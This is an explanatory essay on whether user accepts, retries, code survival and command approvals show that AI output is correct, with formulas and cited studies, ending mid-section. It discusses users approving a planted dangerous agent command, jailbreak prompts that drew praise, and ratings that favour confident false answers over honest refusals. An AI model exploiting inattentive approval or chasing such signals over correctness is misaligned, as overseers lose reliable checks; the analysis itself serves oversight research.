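# Accepts, retries and abandonment as evidence of AI correctness, and the biases that distort them

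## What user behaviour can and cannot say about correctness

When people use AI systems, their reactions to the output can be recorded. A programmer accepts a suggested line of code or types over it. Someone asking a chatbot a question rewords it after reading the answer, or closes the window. Researchers call these reactions implicit feedback, to distinguish them from ratings that a company asks users for. The term comes from work on search engines and recommender systems, where the standard examples are clicks and the time a reader spends on a page. Makers of chat assistants and coding agents now collect the same kind of data to judge their models and sometimes to train them, so they need to know when a user's reaction is evidence that the output was correct.

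An accept is an action that puts an AI's output to use, such as inserting a completion, approving an agent's proposed command, or merging its code. In Cursor, a code editor with a model that predicts the programmer's next edit, the programmer accepts a prediction by pressing Tab (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*).

A retry is a request that the user repeats, rephrases or corrects after seeing an output. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sorted negative feedback in two large collections of chatbot conversations into four categories: the user rephrases the request, points out that the answer is wrong, points this out and adds a correction, or asks for something that was missing. The last category is doubtful evidence of an error, since people also ask for more when the first answer was good.

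Abandonment means the user ends an interaction without taking any further action on the output. They may have left with the answer or given up on getting one.

### Why developers want the signal

Checking an AI system's work properly takes someone who knows the subject and has the time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems in the field, illustrates the difficulty with an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot's reward would be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so developers use quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. The concern, which the paper lists under "scalable oversight", is that these signals only roughly track what people care about.

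Accepts and retries are among the easiest signals to collect. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company learns from ordinary use which suggestions programmers accepted. The data also comes from real tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor uses such data to train its coding agent, Composer. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, but the user is much harder to simulate than the computer. Cursor therefore learns from real users, measuring whether the agent's edits persist in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

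Search engines used people's behaviour as evidence of quality before AI products did, for much the same reasons. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) notes that users rarely agree to give explicit feedback, while search engine logs already hold millions of their choices at almost no cost. An internal Google presentation (2023), which became public as an exhibit in the US antitrust case over search, includes the lines "We do not understand documents. We fake it." Google relied instead on watching how people reacted to documents and storing the reactions. A second Google slide deck describes the results page as an implicit question about which of ten links is best, with the titles and snippets as background and the user's click as the answer.

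A click is evidence only that one result looked more promising than the others the user saw. Joachims cites data from a search engine that ran three ranking methods, which people judged to be clearly different in quality. The average rank of the links that users clicked was almost the same for all three (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04). Users look at the first ten or so results and pick the most promising, whether or not any of them is good. A programmer who accepts a single code suggestion has no other suggestions to compare it with, and is instead comparing it with the effort of writing the line by hand.

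Google seems to have drawn a similar lesson. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a record from the same litigation, the company uses click counts as one of more than a hundred signals but avoids simply predicting clicks, because they are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for a better user experience. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes implicit feedback as relatively underexplored for chat assistants and notes that users seldom click the links in an assistant's answer.

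### Correctness, satisfaction and engagement

An output is correct if it meets a standard that doesn't depend on the user's reaction. For example, code passes a sound test, or a date matches the archive. Satisfaction is whether the user was content with the output, right or wrong. Engagement is how much people use the product. All three often rise together, which makes it tempting to measure whichever is easiest.

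Engagement can rise when results get worse. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe a bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the advertisements looked better beside bad results. A rise in queries therefore doesn't by itself show that users approve of the results.

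Satisfaction tracks correctness more closely, but it can still favour false answers over refusals. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of 18 questions with answers prepared in advance. Some answers were true, some were false, and in most groups some were refusals. At an average level of the personality trait measured, participants rated the false answers 0.82 points less accurate than the true ones on a five-point scale, and were 0.75 points less satisfied with them. Yet they preferred the false answers to refusals by a wide margin. Bare refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5, close to the bottom of the scale. A developer who tuned a model on these ratings would have reason to replace honest refusals with made-up answers. The participants had no stake in the questions, and people who needed the answers might have rated the false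 ones more harshly.

A user can complain about a correct output. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan. When they filtered feedback from real conversations, a model classified only 47.9% of it as applying to every user with the same question.

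The main finding nonetheless supports user feedback as a signal. On the cases that passed the filter, a large model that saw the user's feedback resolved the complaint 89% of the time, against 70% without it. For a small model the figures were 53% and 26%. So users do notice things that models miss. The measure is soft, though, because an AI judge decided whether complaints were resolved, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). An answer that resolves the complaint may also still be incorrect.

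### The accept-rate equation

A small model makes it possible to ask how much an accept is worth. Suppose every output is either correct or wrong, and the user either accepts it or does not. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are correct. Let $s$, the true-accept rate, be the probability that a user accepts a correct output, and $f$, the false-accept rate, the probability that a user accepts a wrong one. The overall accept rate is then

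$$a = ps + (1-p)f.$$

A developer sees $a$ and wants $p$. Solving for it gives

$$p = \frac{a-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose 70% of outputs are correct, and users accept a fraction $s = 0.9$ of the correct outputs and $f = 0.3$ of the wrong ones. The overall accept rate is then $a = 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72$. Anyone who knows $s$ and $f$ can recover the share of correct outputs from the accept rate, since $(a - f)/(s - f) = (0.72 - 0.3)/0.6 = 0.7$. In this example, 87.5% of accepted outputs are correct (0.63 out of 0.72), as are 25% of the rest (0.07 out of 0.28).

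Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests, where a positive test takes the place of an accept. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%. The standard error of the corrected estimate was 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the study that measured those errors included only 32 people without HIV. The same arithmetic appears in research on AI advice, where *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls $s$ the hit rate and $f$ the false alarm rate.

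In the example, the accept rate of 72% is close to the true correctness of 70% only by luck. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through the same two rates for an AI model that grades other models' answers. With the example's rates, the accept rate overstates correctness when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the figure is above. Users would accept 60% of outputs if half were correct and 84% if 90% were correct, so a 40-point gain in correctness raises the accept rate by only 24 points. When two models are compared, the one with the higher accept rate is still the more accurate if $s$ is larger than $f$ and both rates are the same for the two models. If either rate differs between the models, the ranking can be wrong.

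The inverse is undefined when $s = f$, because the denominator is zero and the accept rate is the same whatever the share of correct outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the gap between $s$ and $f$, called Youden's J, is small. An error of one point in the accept rate becomes an error of about 1.7 points in $p$ with a gap of 0.6, and five points with a gap of 0.2. The formula can also return impossible values. An accept rate of 0.95 in the example would put $p$ at 1.08, which means that the assumed $s$ and $f$ cannot both be right for those users. Edwards and colleagues name the lack of good information about these rates as perhaps the largest barrier to using the method.

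*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined cases where a doctor's unaided answer differed from the model's. Doctors adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. In these disagreements, the acceptance rate was therefore $s = 0.64$ for correct answers and $f = 0.35$ for wrong ones.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw explanations from a language model agreed with 84.2% of its correct predictions but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones. If everybody who failed to recover had kept the model's answer, $f$ would be 0.838 and the gap almost nothing. (Some may have rejected it and made a different mistake, so $f$ could be lower.)

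Users can even agree with wrong answers more often than with correct ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that users who saw neither sources nor explanations agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers and 67.2% of correct ones. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, and they caution against generalising. On such questions, a higher accept rate would suggest a less accurate model.

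### What makes an accept informative

The two rates are themselves the result of what users do before they accept. Suppose a user checks an output with probability $e$, and accepts an unchecked output with probability $u$. After checking, the user accepts a correct output with probability $h$ and a wrong one with probability $m$. Then

$$s = (1-e)u + eh, \qquad f = (1-e)u + em.$$

The first term is the same in both, because somebody who has not looked cannot treat right and wrong outputs differently. Subtracting leaves

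$$s - f = e(h-m).$$

An accept is evidence of correctness only to the extent that users check the output and can tell whether it is right. If they never check, or cannot tell, collecting more data does not help.

The example above uses $e = 0.75$, $u = 0.9$, $h = 0.9$ and $m = 0.1$. Users check 75% of outputs, judge 90% of those correctly, and accept 90% of the rest without checking. Unchecked accepts contribute $0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.225$ to each acceptance rate. Checked accepts add 0.675 for correct outputs and 0.075 for wrong ones, so users accept 0.9 of correct outputs and 0.3 of wrong ones. If only the amount of checking changes, the results are as follows.

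| Share of outputs checked ($e$) | $s$ | $f$ | $s-f$ | Accept rate, 70% correct | Accept rate, 50% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Suppose users grow comfortable with a product and go from checking 75% of its outputs to checking 25%. The accept rate rises from 0.72 to 0.84, even though the model is no better. A developer who still assumed $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$ would conclude that 90% of outputs were now correct. Users may already differ from one another in a similar way. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people with more trust in chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, as we would expect if they checked less or were more willing to accept answers they hadn't checked.

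The other factor, $h - m$, depends on the user and the subject. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 conversations, in which 9 of the 12 responses that made factual claims contained an error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number slightly off or an invented book by a real author, and in two cases the user chose the option with the most mistakes. One user, an expert in Italian comics, questioned the model until it made something up, and noticed the fabrication. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda. Both users were paying attention, but on those subjects $h - m$ would be close to 1 for the comics expert and perhaps below zero for the other.

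Using one $e$ in both formulas assumes that checking does not depend on correctness. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) makes a similar simplification for search. It models the probability of a click as the probability that the user examines a result multiplied by the probability that the user then chooses it. Examination depends only on the result's rank on the page, not its relevance, and people look at lower results less often (position bias). In the simplest version, users click a result exactly when they have examined it and it is relevant, so $u = 0$, $h = 1$ and $m = 0$ in the notation above. AI outputs are harder to interpret mainly because $u$ is not zero, since users can accept a completion without checking it but can't click a search result they haven't seen.

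The assumption can fail in either direction. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, participants spent less time on a question when the answer was wrong (0.89 minutes against 1.05). Time is only a rough measure of checking, and those were the deliberately hard questions, but persuasive errors would also lead users to check wrong answers less. If users checked 75% of correct outputs and only 50% of wrong ones, $f$ in the example would rise to 0.5 and the accept rate to 0.78, and the old formula would estimate 80% correct when the true figure is 70%. Users would check errors that look odd more often. If they checked 95% of wrong outputs, $f$ would fall to 0.14 and the same formula would give 62%.

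## Interpreting accepts: completions, approvals and code that is kept

An accept can take anywhere from half a second to several weeks, because the term covers pressing Tab to insert a line of code, approving a command proposed by an agent, and leaving the agent's code in place for a month. A longer wait gives programmers more time to notice mistakes, but also more time to change the code for unrelated reasons.

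### Completions

A completion tool displays suggested code in grey at the cursor. If the programmer keeps typing instead of accepting it, the suggestion disappears. The acceptance rate is the fraction of displayed suggestions that programmers insert.

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, looked for the measure that best matched how productive programmers felt. They surveyed users of GitHub Copilot, then in free preview and running on a model now long out of date, and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of logs. Programmers accepted 27% of suggestions. Across users, the acceptance rate had a correlation of 0.24 with the average answer to twelve questions about productivity, and no other measure in the logs correlated more strongly.

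The researchers also found that, on average, 64% of a user's accepted completions were unchanged after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes. The share of accepted code that persisted barely predicted the survey answers, with a correlation of 0.06 at 30 seconds and zero at ten minutes. This was so even though persistence looks like a more careful measure than acceptance, since a programmer who accepts code and then deletes it has wasted time on both steps.

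Ziegler and colleagues explain this by noting that a suggestion can help even if the programmer has to rework it. A later version of the study, *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, concludes that the gains depend less on whether suggestions are correct than on whether they are a useful starting point. If that's right, programmers knowingly accept a good deal of wrong code, and the false-accept rate $f$ can be high even when nobody is careless. We can't tell from the study how high $f$ is, because nobody checked whether the code was correct.

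The acceptance rate can also change while the model stays the same. GitHub changed neither the model nor the way it built prompts during the study, yet users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions in working hours and 23.5% at weekends. Personal habit seems to explain this better than the day itself, since people who normally coded on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions when they worked at a weekend. Junior developers accepted more than senior ones. Differences of this size could hide a small improvement in the model or be mistaken for one.

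A tool can also raise its acceptance rate by changing what it offers, and Ziegler and colleagues warned that cutting suggestions in half would do this. Suppose a programmer sees ten suggestions and accepts three, a rate of 30%. Now the tool offers the first half of each suggestion, and the second half only if the programmer accepts the first. The programmer gets the same code but presses Tab six times instead of three, so the tool records six accepts against seven rejections and the rate rises to 46%.

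According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also optimises for accepted-and-retained characters, the amount of suggested text that programmers insert and then keep, so cutting a suggestion in half doesn't improve the result.

In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested for the same bias. They trained a model on Copilot logs to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion, then used it to choose between possible completions for 164 Python problems. Every option was the beginning of a correct solution, from the first token (a word or symbol) up to the whole function, so the best choice was always the whole function. When the prompt already contained one to three lines of the solution,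 the top-ranked option lay within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was a single token. With only the problem description in the prompt, the preference for short completions disappeared.

This happens because the first line of a completion is more likely to be right than all of its lines together. If each line is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, then a seven-line completion (the median length in the experiment) is right 48% of the time. Choosing whatever users are most likely to accept therefore favours fragments, even if users judge every suggestion perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that their model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, so it may have picked up a bias towards short code from Copilot itself.

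The main proposal in the same paper is to hide suggestions that the programmer would probably reject. In the test data, programmers accepted 22.5% of the suggestions they saw. The method could have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. Hiding them would raise the acceptance rate to about 38% without improving the suggestions. (The paper reports 45.6% because it reduces the accepted share by 4.6 per cent instead of subtracting 4.6 percentage points.) Fewer interruptions may well make the product better, but the higher rate would not be evidence that the model is more accurate.

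Measuring accepted-and-retained characters can reveal some failures that counting accepts doesn't. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) count the accepted characters per user that programmers have not reverted after 30 seconds or five minutes. In one experiment, they replaced two older models with a single new one. The number of accepted suggestions didn't change significantly (up 2.9%, ± 7.5 points), but retained characters fell by 13.3% at 30 seconds. After a similar fall in an earlier experiment, the team suspected that programmers were accepting suggestions that started well, then rewriting them because they were incomplete.

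The measure also seems less sensitive to how suggestions are displayed. Copilot normally reveals a completion piece by piece as the model produces it. When the team turned this off and kept the same model, users accepted 10.2% fewer suggestions, partly because they saw 6.5% fewer. Retained characters showed no clear change. But because the measure counts characters, longer suggestions raise it even if programmers keep the same fraction of what they accept. Programmers can also rarely find a subtle bug within five minutes, though that is enough time to notice a missing bracket.

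An accept may depend on what the programmer was doing as well as on the suggestion itself. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their sessions and label what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared. Adding those labels raised the accuracy of predicted accepts from 62% to 84%. The programmers already knew the outcomes when they did the labelling, which may have influenced the labels.

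Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, predicted accepts without using the suggested code. They studied 66,239 logged suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company. Their inputs were the recent history of the developer and the project, including how often earlier suggestions had been accepted, and the version of the code editor. The predictions were right 97.3% of the time, but always predicting a rejection would score about 90%, because the developers rejected roughly nine in ten suggestions. On a test set with equal numbers of accepts and rejections, accuracy was 92.2%. Accepted and rejected suggestions did not differ significantly in length or in similarity to the surrounding code.

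This doesn't show that developers ignore the code. The editor version was the strongest predictor, and the company confirmed that newer editors tended to come with newer models, so some of the predictive power may reflect real differences in quality. Unexpectedly, though, accepts were more common on the older versions. A developer's history also depends on how well the model handles that developer's kind of work. Still, if two models serve different groups of developers, the difference in their acceptance rates may mostly reflect differences between the developers.

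### Approvals

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. An approval is an accept in that it lets the command run, but the user only has to decide whether the command is safe, not whether the work is correct, so a harmless command that achieves nothing still deserves approval.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts, because most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. The post also describes an experiment that tests this more directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The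 refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these numbers to argue for its own alternative, an automated check that replaces most of the prompts, so it had an interest in human review looking poor. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline over a session. Testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may be over-represented among the late cases.

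How much should an approval change our view of a command? The likelihood ratio answers this. It compares how often people react in a certain way to safe commands with how often they react that way to dangerous ones. If we treat nearly all prompts in ordinary use as safe, then

$$\frac{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{dangerous})} = \frac{0.97}{0.864} \approx 1.12,$$

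$$\frac{P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{safe})} = \frac{0.136}{0.03} \approx 4.5.$$

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. An approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only slightly, to about one in 1,120, while a refusal raises it to about one in 220. A refusal is much stronger evidence, but almost every refused command would still be safe. People also refuse commands because they want the agent to do something else.

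These ratios are only illustrative, because the 97% comes from people doing their own work and the 13.6% from paid testers. The same is true of the ratios in the next table, which repeats the calculation for different points in a session and assumes that users approve 97% of safe commands throughout.

| Point in the session | Dangerous commands refused | Approval favours "safe" by | Refusal favours "dangerous" by |
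|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 1.17 | 5.7 |
| All sessions | 13.6% | 1.12 | 4.5 |
| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.02 | 1.7 |

By the end of a long session, an approval provides almost no evidence that a command is safe. In the accept-rate equation, the gap between $s$ and $f$ is only about 0.11 here, so an error of one percentage point in the approval rate would become an error of about nine points in the estimated share of safe commands.

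That gap equals $e(h-m)$, the share of outputs that users check multiplied by how well they can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. There is evidence that both factors are low for permission prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners said they had stopped checking what the agent showed them when they were rushed or tired, or had too much to read. A user who approves one prompt after another may therefore be acting out of habit or haste, not because they trust the agent more.

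Even people who read the prompt may be unable to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports and counts 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. One prompt was for running `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but executes whatever code the script contains. In such cases $h-m$ is close to zero, and asking users to pay more attention wouldn't help much.

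According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of permission requests. They may reject more plans because there is more to read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that abstract plans and previews of file changes give the reviewer the most information, while most approval prompts are a raw command on a single line. But rejecting a plan is also an easy way to ask for something different before the work starts, so the rejected plans were not necessarily all wrong. I expect an approved plan to be better evidence of correctness than an approved command, but Anthropic's experiment planted only commands, so it gives no false-accept rate for plans.

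Many commands run without individual approval. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A developer who logs every executed command as an accept would therefore overcount approvals.

### Code that stays

When an agent does a larger piece of work, it often submits its changes as a pull request, a proposal to change a project. A developer reviews the request and accepts the changes by merging it. Anyone with access to the codebase can later measure how much of that code remains.

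Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe Cursor's keep rate, which is the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. Cursor takes a low keep rate to mean that users had to repair the work by hand or send the agent back to fix it. The company uses the measure to compare versions of its agent on live traffic, and it trains Composer on a similar signal.

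The fraction of lines kept is a crude measure of correctness. Suppose an agent writes a 40-line function with one reversed comparison. The user fixes that line and keeps the other 97.5% of the code, even though the function was wrong. Another user gets a correct function and renames a variable that appears on 30 of its 40 lines. If the tool counts edited lines as lost, it records only a quarter of that code as kept.

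Timing matters too. Let $c$ be the probability that someone removes the code for unrelated reasons before the measurement, for example because they dropped the feature or reorganised the project. If the code is wrong, let $d$ be the probability that someone finds the error by then and removes the code because of it. Treating the two as independent, correct code survives with probability $s = 1-c$ and wrong code with probability $f = (1-c)(1-d)$, so

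$$s - f = (1-c)d.$$

Both probabilities grow with time. The values of $c$ and $d$ in this table are invented, but they show how the evidence changes.

| Time since the accept | $c$ | $d$ | $s$ | $f$ | Survival favours "correct" by | Removal favours "wrong" by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| One month | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
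| One year | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 1.2 |

Code removed within minutes was probably unwanted, but after a year it could have been removed for almost any reason. Survival, by contrast, becomes stronger evidence with time, provided that people use the code. If an agent writes the wrong response to a payment failure that almost never happens, $d$ may still be close to zero after a year, so the code's survival is very weak evidence that it is correct.

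*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares merges and code survival as signals for training a critic, a model that reads a record of an agent's work and predicts whether the agent succeeded. The paper divides conversations with a coding agent into segments, each running from a user's request to when the agent finishes. Several segments can contribute to one pull request. If a developer merges it, all of them count as merged, including any whose code a later segment replaced.

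Code survival is the share of lines written in a segment that remain in the final merged changes. If 150 of a segment's 200 lines remain, the segment scores 0.75. Survival is measured only up to the merge, so it misses errors that people discover later, which Cursor's keep rate can pick up. Only 4% of segments had a survival score, and only 6% had a merge result.

The critic trained on merges reached an AUC of 0.58, and the one trained on survival reached 0.69. AUC is the probability that a critic ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. Each critic was predicting its own target, so the difference suggests that survival is easier to predict from the record of the work, which doesn't make it a better measure of correctness.

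The gap also depends on how the critics were trained and how success was defined. Both critics had learned to predict 24 features of the interaction as well, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user. Without those features, the AUCs were 0.64 for merges and 0.65 for survival. The 0.69 for survival came from counting a segment as a success only if all of its code survived. When the researchers lowered the threshold to half the code, the AUC fell to 0.54.

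A fairer comparison uses the same standard for both critics. Wang and colleagues had each critic pick the best of eight attempts at each programming task from SWE-bench, a benchmark that checks solutions with tests. They included only tasks on which some attempts passed and others failed.

| Method of choosing | Chosen attempts that passed |
|---|---|
| At random | 57.9% |
| Critic trained on merges alone | 57.1% |
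| Critic trained on survival alone | 63.6% |
| Critic trained on merges and the 24 features | 72.1% |
| Critic trained on survival and the 24 features | 73.8% |

The critic trained only on merges did no better than chance here. The one trained only on survival did somewhat better, but it did worse than chance when choosing among four attempts by one of the two models tested. Most of the improvement came from the 24 features, and once the critics had those, the outcome they were trained on made little difference. So survival seems to carry some information about correctness, but not much. The researchers use it as a learning signal and not as ground truth.

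How long merged code survives depends heavily on where it is. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects to test the worry that developers soon rewrite code from AI agents. Developers did not modify agent code sooner than human code in the same projects, and with each pull request weighted equally, they modified agents' lines at 0.83 times the rate of human lines. The size of this advantage is uncertain, and a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), argues that measurement choices determine the result.

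*Will It Survive?* also found that a file's size and recent changes were better than the code itself at predicting whether developers would modify an agent's code. Code in frequently edited files tends to change more than code in rarely edited ones, whether or not it is correct. An agent that mostly works on rarely edited files will therefore have a high keep rate.

Cursor's live experiments should largely avoid this problem, because they run the versions side by side and busy files should turn up about equally often in each group. But the experiments would not correct for differences in how easily users notice errors. If a new version makes as many mistakes as the old one but users take longer to find them, its keep rate will go up.

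## Interpreting retries: rephrased requests and corrections

When a programmer deletes an agent's code, the log rarely shows why. A retry is easier to interpret because the user has to write another request and often gives a reason.

Developers of search engines and voice assistants were the first to work with retries. When someone searches for "jaguar speed", gets pages about cars and then types "jaguar animal speed", the reformulated query suggests that the first results were no use. But people also reformulate queries because they learned from the first results what to look for, so one reformulation is weak evidence. Retries are clearer evidence with voice assistants. If a person asks for a song, hears a different one and repeats the request in other words a few seconds later, the assistant probably misheard. Developers can find such cases by looking for two similar requests close together.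 This works because the request is short and has one right response. It is less reliable for chatbots, because someone who asks for a business plan may send ten similar messages in a row while everything is going well.

### Five kinds of follow-up

Liu and colleagues take their four kinds of negative feedback from a scheme by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, which also includes praise. The table applies the scheme to a user who has asked a chatbot to plot a company's monthly sales.

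| Type | Example | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Draw one bar per month with total sales." | The first request was vague |
| Pointing out an error | "The March figure is wrong." | The user misremembers the figure |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "March is wrong, it should be 412." | The user's own data gave a different number |
| Asking for clarification | "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" | The label is a new requirement |
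| Praise | "Great job!" | The user has not compared the plot with the data |

A message that simply starts another task counts as no feedback.

Users also retry out of taste or curiosity. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper from Alibaba on training coding agents, quotes real messages from software engineers to a coding assistant. One engineer asked for a summary in a few paragraphs because the answer was too broken up, which is a complaint about style. A student who asks why a proof works, and then asks again about one step, may have received a correct answer both times.

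A complaint is stronger evidence of an error when users rarely complain about correct answers. Suppose 70% of answers are correct, and users complain about 40% of the wrong ones and 8% of the correct ones (both complaint rates are invented). Users then complain about 17.6% of all answers, since $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.08 = 0.176$, and 68% of the answers they complain about are wrong. Of the answers that draw no complaint, 22% are wrong, compared with 30% overall. As with refused commands, the rarer reaction is the stronger evidence. Silence is weak evidence of correctness because users who spot an error may fix it themselves, and the last answer in a conversation has no next message.

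### Recognising feedback

A developer with millions of conversations needs a program to find the complaints. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used simple properties of people's later messages, such as whether they were long or joyful, to label a social chatbot's replies as good or bad. A long message may well be a good sign in small talk, but one sent to a coding assistant could be a list of bugs.

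Single words are not much more reliable as signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) treats "don't", "no" and "not" as frequent signs of dissatisfaction with the previous answer, and thanks as a sign of satisfaction, alongside quality scores from a language model. But a programmer may use "not" only to state a requirement, such as a login page that does not store passwords. A sentence can also contain both praise and a complaint, as in one message that Liu and colleagues found: "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step".

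To test how reliably people can identify feedback in user messages, Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They took 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users visit a website to compare chatbots, and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their conversations. Two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, about half of the total, so that their labels could be compared. Cohen's kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 for the exact type. This is good agreement, though both labellers had helped run the study.

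In the longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. This probably overstates how often people complain, because the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier collection that researchers had built around examples of feedback.

An automatic detector did much worse than the people. Liu and colleagues gave whole conversations to GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, and it found only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback. Of the messages it flagged, 61.1% contained feedback. It found 69.2% when the researchers gave it short excerpts that always ended in feedback, which is an easier task than finding feedback in real logs. A current model would very likely do better on both tasks.

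False alarms lower the share of flagged answers that are wrong, while random misses only reduce the number flagged. In the invented example above, 68% of the answers that drew a complaint were wrong. If a detector finds only 36% of the complaints, chosen at random, and never raises a false alarm, 68% of the flagged answers are still wrong. If it also flags 5% of the messages that contain no complaint, the figure falls to 50%. Ordinary messages far outnumber complaints, so even a low false-alarm rate adds many false flags.

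Detectors probably also miss some kinds of corrections more often than others. A detector will catch "this is wrong" more easily than a polite request to look at one part again, so a model with polite users could seem more accurate than it is.

Liu and colleagues also found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than others. They used an automatic tool to score 1,000 prompts that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 chosen at random from each collection. In the examples they read, users thanked the model for not refusing an improper request. Many of the LMSYS prompts that led to praise were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to go further. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some responses to jailbreaks.

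In WildChat, by contrast, the prompts that led to praise were on average the best written of the three groups, which suggests that some users were praising good answers to demanding questions. Refusals don't explain the complaints either, because they made up less than 3% of answers in both collections and were about as common before praise as before complaints.

### The good-to-bad ratio in ChatGPT

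OpenAI has applied the same idea on a much larger scale. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. GPT-5 then labelled each exchange good, bad or unknown, based on signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message. To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations. OpenAI published the prompts for the study's other classifiers but not for this one.

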